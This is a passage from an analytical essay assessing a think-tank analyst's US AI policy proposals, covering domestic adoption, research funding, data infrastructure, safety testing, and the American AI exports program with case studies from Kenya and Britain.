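Omaar borrowed a working method, "Scan, Pilot, Scale", from Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan. Officials keep looking for promising uses of AI, test them in public services and expand the ones that work. The method is sensible because it commits little money until there is some evidence. But Britain had published the plan only two months earlier, so she could recommend its design but could not yet point to results.

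Her Chinese example was Xiaomi's "lights-out" smartphone factory, which runs day and night without human workers. She said that China's approach to automation was "concrete proof of what proactive policy can achieve". One factory shows only that full automation is possible for one product, not how common such factories are or whether they are profitable, and she didn't identify any policy that caused Xiaomi to build it. To show that policy made the difference, she would have needed to compare similar firms with and without government help, or adoption rates before and after a program began.

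The call for a national AI strategy predates Omaar's work. The submission cites a December 2018 report for the Center in which Joshua New argued that the United States needed one. In her 2024 report on China, Omaar called for a national adoption roadmap. In September 2025, she wrote about a South Korean law that combines strategy, promotion and regulation. According to ITIF's summary, she considered the combination powerful but thought that blunt regulatory mandates could undermine it.

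### Research on hospitals, disaster response and supply chains

Governments usually fund AI for scientific discovery, such as new drugs or better weather models. In her most original request, Omaar asked for research to give equal attention to "structural transformation", meaning the use of AI to improve the systems that put discoveries to use. For example, AI could help a hospital allocate scarce beds better or a relief agency move supplies faster, even without a new medicine or a better climate model.

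She argued that the market would underfund this work. A new drug can earn a lot of money, but the reward for improving how a hospital system runs is less clear. Bureaucracy and regulation also make these systems hard to change, and earlier attempts at reform had struggled. The argument is plausible, particularly where the benefits go to patients or the public rather than to whoever pays for the software.

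Her own example complicates this, though. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old in Wisconsin, went to a nursing home to recover from a broken leg and ankle. His insurer, UnitedHealthcare, used an AI model to decide how long to cover his care and allegedly stopped paying too soon. The company did have a reason to pay for AI in healthcare administration, but it was to control its own costs. The market may therefore supply plenty of administrative AI but too little of the kind that serves patients, which is a somewhat different failure from the one she described.

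As a remedy, she pointed to INVASE, a technique from researchers at Cambridge. One neural network picks out the patient details that might have driven a decision, such as age or the severity of an injury. A second network checks how well those details account for what the insurer's model produced. Investigators can see which factors mattered without examining the model's inner workings. Omaar's claim that INVASE "ensures" fair and accurate decisions is too strong, because a regulator, a court or the insurer still has to act when the technique reveals that a model relied on the wrong factor.

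She wrote little else on federal research funding. Her 2024 report recommended distributing federal money faster, but none of the twelve publications ITIF lists for her between August 2025 and April 2026 is about research funding. One of them, on using cheap AI tools to improve Philadelphia's trash collection, applies her idea of structural transformation to a city.

### Data, contracts and testing

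Omaar thought the United States treated data more as a problem to regulate than as an asset. She proposed a National Data Foundation, which would do for data what the National Science Foundation does for research. It would pay for new datasets in areas such as healthcare, energy and manufacturing, put government data into usable formats, and support techniques for sharing sensitive data without exposing it. She considered Britain's planned National Data Library insufficient because it would mostly organize data that public bodies already hold, and in many fields the data AI developers need doesn't exist yet. She didn't give a budget for the foundation or estimate how much the lack of data was holding American AI back.

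Omaar's request on government purchasing was more modest. She wanted the Office of Management and Budget to write voluntary standard contract terms for AI, so that agencies and sellers would start from the same definitions. This would help start-ups with no experience of federal contracts, since companies in Virginia and New York were winning most of them. It would also keep agencies from borrowing the European Union's model clauses, one of which asks for error-free and complete data. Omaar said this was often impossible or unnecessary, and the clause is one of her few concrete examples of a rule that could make AI harder to supply.

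Omaar also wanted to keep the government's AI Safety Institute, which set standards but did not make laws. She wanted it to focus less on testing models before release and more on how they perform in use. It would run a national database of AI incidents, modeled on those for medical devices and aviation accidents, and another of weaknesses in AI models. It would also publish free testing tools and work with other countries on the safety of open-weight models. She expected good federal evidence to reduce the demand for conflicting state laws.

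Evaluation after release works well for frequent, reversible harms, such as faulty insurance decisions, but much less well for catastrophic risks, because the first serious incident may be the one that safety rules are meant to prevent. A national database would also need companies to report their failures, which they have little reason to do voluntarily. The California and New York laws make reporting compulsory, which her federal program did not.

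### The AI Action Plan and the November votes

Omaar welcomed the AI Action Plan when it came out in July 2025, saying it showed the administration was "serious about winning the global AI race". The plan proposed much of what she had asked for, including sandboxes and special efforts in healthcare, energy and agriculture, a shared procurement toolbox for federal agencies, and an export program for American AI. It also called for better scientific datasets, but not for a National Data Foundation.

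The plan's approach to state laws is easier to criticize. It directed federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI funding, a milder form of preemption than the Senate had just rejected, but it didn't propose binding federal safety rules to replace the state ones. Omaar had warned in her submission that states would keep filling the gap if the federal government left one, and they did. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) criticizes the belief behind such policies, that a country becomes safer by dropping safety oversight in order to dominate AI. He calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that AI's security risks call for stronger regulation. This applies only partly to Omaar, who wanted to keep the federal safety institute and would have accepted much of SB 53 as national law.

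She welcomed the plan but said Americans would support it only if they saw "tangible improvements" in everyday life, and the first one she listed was lower energy bills. In February 2026 she opposed the GRID Act, a bill meant to protect consumers from price spikes, because she thought it punished data centers for a badly designed electricity market. In April she argued that with the right policies, data centers could stabilize prices by adjusting their demand to suit the grid.

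On 3 November 2026, people in ten states voted on more than 40 local measures about data centers, and Trahan reports that they chose limits in all but one. The next morning, Goldman Sachs warned investors that short-term moratoriums could affect about 45 percent of the planned growth in American data center capacity, according to Hashim. These local votes don't measure what people think of AI in general, but they are what one would expect from Omaar's condition if people notice the drawbacks of AI before the benefits. If the Goldman Sachs estimate is even roughly right, local opposition could slow American AI far more than the reporting rules she criticized in California and New York.

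## Selling American AI abroad: the evidence from Kenya and Britain

On 23 July 2025, the day his administration published the AI Action Plan, President Trump signed an executive order to help American companies sell AI abroad. In the White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), he gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up an American AI Exports Program. Companies apply to it in groups, or consortia, and each consortium has to offer a "full-stack" package with five parts:

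- chips, servers, data storage, cloud services and networking
- systems for preparing and labeling data
- AI models
- security for those models
- applications for particular uses, such as healthcare or farming

A consortium also has to name the countries it wants to sell to, explain who will own and run the data centers, and list the federal help it wants. Packages the Commerce Secretary selects get priority access to federal loans, loan guarantees, equity investment and political risk insurance. They still have to comply with export controls.

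Omaar welcomed the order in *President Trump's AI Executive Orders Will Advance US Goals*. She expected better financing and American pressure on foreign policies that disadvantage American AI to open more markets. She also linked the order to another new one that made data centers easier to build in the United States. She argued that with enough capacity at home, Washington could stop using foreign deals to make up for its own shortage and instead use them to reduce other countries' reliance on Chinese systems.

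### Her earlier proposals for Africa

Omaar had asked for something similar in March. In her 2025 submission, she warned that the United States was losing to China in the race to become Africa's preferred AI partner. Her main evidence was an April 2024 agreement on AI between Beijing and the African Union, which she contrasted with America's "vague commitments and diplomatic statements". The contrast is weaker than it looks, because the agreement was itself a policy statement, according to the source she cites for it. She said China had pledged significant investments but didn't report how much it had spent.

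She wanted Washington to copy two arrangements it already had with India. One removes regulatory barriers and encourages companies in the two countries to work together on new technology, and the other ties AI investment to manufacturing, market access and supply chains. She didn't explain how to adapt an arrangement between two governments to the African Union, which has 55 member states.

Her other proposal was to keep American open-weight models freely available, because developers who build on a country's models tend to form lasting ties with it. She noted that many African developers already preferred DeepSeek. In *The Other AI Race*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, Lu and Winter-Levy (2025) agreed that open models matter in poorer countries, but they wanted American companies to think very hard before openly releasing their most advanced models. They proposed matching each Chinese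 release with an open American model that is as good or slightly better. This approach gives up the advantage of being first but adds little danger, because a similarly capable model is already public.

### Choosing partners and making them an offer

Omaar gave her fullest advice on exports in August 2025, in *The Hard Part Won't Be Exporting US AI*. She first compared how China and the United States finance projects abroad. Chinese state banks lend foreign governments the full cost of a project on easy terms, and those governments then hire Chinese companies to build it. The two main American agencies, the Export-Import Bank and the International Development Finance Corporation, mostly offer guarantees, insurance or part of the financing, which leaves much of the commercial risk with the American company. She argued that the United States therefore can't match China everywhere and should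 choose countries that want AI and have good digital foundations but too little capital or computing power, such as Kenya and Nigeria.

She was right about the constraint, though it comes more from the scale and rules of the available help than from the kinds on offer. The executive order lists direct loans and equity investments among the tools agencies can use. But according to Lu and Winter-Levy, the Export-Import Bank authorized only $8.4 billion in 2024, compared with $117.5 billion at the World Bank. The Export-Import Bank also normally requires at least 51 percent of a project's value to come from American goods or services. It has a program for competing with China in ten sectors, including AI, but between 2020 and 2023, 88 percent of the program's support went to renewable energy and wireless communications.

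The risk that worries American companies remains under Chinese lending too, but much of it moves to the Chinese banks and the borrowing government. Lu and Winter-Levy note that Chinese banks have often lent to borrowers who were unlikely to repay, and that Beijing may now be reconsidering its lending as those debts grow. By leaving this out, Omaar makes the Chinese model look easier to sustain than it may be.

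Second, she advised shaping each offer around the buyer's goals in areas such as farming, education and healthcare. She thought a prepackaged bundle would treat countries as clients, when many wanted to build their own capacity. Third, she wanted binding agreements that guaranteed access to American AI even if relations changed, because governments feared that Washington could cut them off.

Finally, Omaar told the United States to compete on economic results and stop presenting itself as the democratic alternative to China. She thought sudden changes to American aid and an inconsistent foreign policy had used up the goodwill that pitch relied on. This is plausible, but she also reported in her own submission that African leaders had welcomed China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which includes the principle that AI should remain under human control. Principles seem to have helped China,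 so the American problem may have been a lack of credibility or money rather than the talk of values itself.

Lu and Winter-Levy had made much the same case less than a month earlier, also favoring Kenya and Nigeria, tailored offers and fewer lectures. The agreement between two think tanks is mildly reassuring, but both relied on the same general picture of Chinese lending, and neither could cite an American success.

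### Konza Technopolis

Omaar's example of China doing this well is Konza Technopolis, a smart city project led by the Kenyan government. By Omaar's account, China financed the project with loans, and Huawei built a national data center and a communications network and supplied systems for public safety and traffic management. Local workers received training to run and maintain the equipment, and AI literacy hackathons and other programs were meant to help Kenyans build their own services on it.

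Omaar is the only source for these details. She doesn't give the size or terms of the loans, the number of people trained, or an example of a service they built. Lu and Winter-Levy independently describe a wider pattern of China providing financing along with complete packages of digital infrastructure, but they don't discuss Konza.

If Omaar's account is accurate, Konza shows that a supplier can combine lending, construction and training in one offer, and that an African government will accept it. It doesn't show that such projects are typical, or that Kenya is better off. Judging whether Kenya has benefited would require knowing how much of the data center's capacity Kenyans use, whether the government can comfortably repay the loans, and what became of the trainees. Omaar also has no comparable American project in Kenya, so she can't separate the effect of Chinese financing from that of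 a better-designed offer.

Konza is also an odd example to use against prepackaged bundles, because Huawei delivered something very like one, with a data center, a network and the applications to run on them. The clearest differences from the American plan are the loans and the training, which support her point about money and local skills more than her point about tailoring.

### Britain and two meanings of AI sovereignty

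A country that wants to build up its own capacity may also want to favor its own suppliers, a problem Omaar addressed in September 2025 in *AI Sovereignty Makes Everyone Weaker*. She was responding to Michael Kratsios, a White House technology adviser, who had told Asian and Pacific governments that American export packages would give them AI sovereignty. A country that imports AI depends on someone else's technology, so it is not sovereign in the sense of being self-sufficient. Omaar explained that Kratsios meant control over foreign AI. She considered both kinds of sovereignty protectionist.

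Britain was her example of the second kind. It works with American companies such as Anthropic and Nvidia and isn't trying to replace them. But its plan for expanding computing capacity, which Omaar quotes, favors infrastructure that is "physically located in the UK and strategically aligned with our national goals". She concluded that if two foreign services were equally secure and capable, Britain would give better market access to the one located in Britain.

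Omaar rejected both of the British government's justifications. The first was security. She said that a server's location doesn't guarantee its safety or change a company's duties under privacy law, and that a local facility can be more exposed to supply-chain disruption than a foreign cloud service. The second was the hope of building up British industry, which she called protectionism.

Omaar has a good point about security, but she overstates how closed Britain's market is. The location requirement is about where the computers are, so an American company could meet it by building in Britain. By her own account, it also applies to important government-led projects, not to everything British businesses buy. The requirement raises costs for foreign suppliers but doesn't shut them out. I worry more about the words "strategically aligned" being used as a loophole than about their effect as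 a rule.

 Officials could use them to favor a British company without giving a technical reason.

The United States has similar preferences. Applicants to the export program must state how much of their hardware is American-made, and the Export-Import Bank has its 51 percent rule. These also look protectionist by Omaar's standard, but she didn't discuss them.

Omaar did criticize American tariffs, arguing that they make calls for openness less credible and make sovereignty abroad look like self-defense, so that each side's protectionism encourages the other's. She cited a British government study of the AI sector in which some businesses called for sovereign AI because they worried about relying on American technology. The study is real but limited evidence for this cycle. The businesses mentioned trade disputes, but also access to cloud infrastructure and the prices set by major providers,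 and those two concerns would remain even if the United States dropped its tariffs.

### Sovereignty as protection against a cut-off

Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, are more sympathetic to AI sovereignty. They define it as a range of ways for a country to make its own decisions about critical AI, and consider many of the motives legitimate. One is resilience, because export controls have shown governments that they can lose access to essential technology. They share Omaar's concern about protectionism and wasted public money, and conclude that almost no country can build the whole AI stack itself. They recommend "managed interdependence", in which a country works out which layers it depends on others for, uses several suppliers, and adopts technical standards that make switching easier.

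Omaar accepted the fear behind this argument as valid in August, when she called for binding guarantees of access. In September she treated the measures countries take in response to it as protectionism. The two positions are consistent only if American guarantees are reliable enough to make those measures unnecessary.

In June 2026 the US government moved to restrict foreign access to Mythos, a frontier model made by Anthropic. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, told Nolan (2026) in *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk* that the move had "woken everyone up". Gomez has a commercial interest in saying so, because Cohere sells models that customers run on their own computers, where the company can't switch them off. Still, the move was what Omaar said partners feared. Nolan doesn't report its legal basis or how long it lasted, so the episode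 is evidence that Washington will consider such restrictions, but not that they are common.

The episode strengthens Omaar's August argument and weakens her September one. Governments had good reason both to want a guarantee and not to rely on one. A convincing guarantee would have to bind later presidents and Congress, and Omaar didn't say what legal form could do that.

Omaar's skepticism about location holds up here, because putting servers in Britain wouldn't solve the problem either if the model on them still belonged to an American company that had to obey Washington. An open-weight model on a country's own hardware gives better protection, because nobody can recall a copy it has already downloaded. In March Omaar had proposed promoting such models, but she didn't offer them in either article as an answer to the fear of a cut-off. Even Gomez doesn't recommend full self-sufficiency.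 He told Nolan that countries should find several partners for the layers they can't supply themselves, which is close to managed interdependence.

Some American strategists also see the ability to cut off access as an advantage. Lu and Winter-Levy favored exporting cloud computing partly because the United States can limit it when necessary, and they described it as a way to deny access to adversaries. Omaar's guarantees would give up some of that leverage to gain trust. She never weighed the lost leverage against the trust gained, although her submission also asked for tougher export controls.

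Washington tightened its control over chip exports in November 2026. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk of diversion. Chips for companies with American headquarters or parent companies are exempt if those companies meet reporting requirements. The bureau has a security reason for this, but a Brazilian or Indonesian company now faces a licensing requirement in its own country that an American competitor can avoid.

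### The export program by late 2026

The Commerce Department launched the program on 21 October 2025, according to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program*. That December, the Center sent recommendations to the department's International Trade Administration, which runs the program. Omaar's byline is on the Center's summary, *Comments to ITA on the AI Exports Program* (2025).

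The first recommendation in the Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to International Trade Administration Regarding the American AI Exports Program* (2025) is that the program should open difficult markets and stay out of deals that companies can make themselves. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI were already selling abroad without it. The Center also wanted the government to rank regions separately for commercial and strategic value. It warned against automatically favoring countries that appear on both lists, because one country offering a large commercial gain and another offering a large strategic gain might together be worth more.

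The Center gave allies a larger role than Omaar's August article had. It suggested that Washington and Paris jointly promote open-weight models from Nvidia and the French company Mistral in places where China was gaining influence. It also proposed working through aid programs that already support African AI, such as one that Britain, Canada and Sweden fund in Southern Africa. This is a practical response to the shortage of American money.

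The comments are less strict about sovereignty than the September article. They would let partner countries set rules for AI within their borders, provided those countries didn't exclude American companies or favor their own. But that condition conflicts with Omaar's August advice to help countries build their own capacity, since a government trying to start a local AI industry will often want to buy from local companies first. The comments also omit her proposal for binding guarantees of access, even though the Center was addressing the department that runs export controls.

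The International Trade Administration's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026) invited applications from 1 April to 30 June. Consortia submitted 78 applications, according to the agency's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026), which lists government advocacy, access to federal financing and faster review of export licenses as possible benefits. Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026) reports that the department had selected 33 consortia by 19 November, including one with Salesforce. By then the program had been renamed American SI Exports, with "SI" standing for "Super Intelligence".

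The program's design only partly follows the Center's advice. On the program's website, the U.S. Department of Commerce describes the standing packages as a "menu" for foreign buyers, the same image the Center had criticized in December. The department also plans "on-demand" consortia. Companies would form these for a particular deal and would need to supply only the layers it requires, which would be closer to the tailored offers Omaar wanted.

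Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, shared the Center's concern that the government might approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. The list of 33 can't show whether this is happening, because selection gives a consortium help with selling but doesn't mean it has sold anything. A better test would be whether federal financing leads to projects that companies would otherwise have avoided in countries such as Kenya and Nigeria.

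The largest deal Washington announced that November was with Qatar. It allows exports of tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced American chips to the country, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Qatar is rich enough to pay for its own data centers, so the deal provides little evidence of whether the United States can compete with Chinese lending in Africa.
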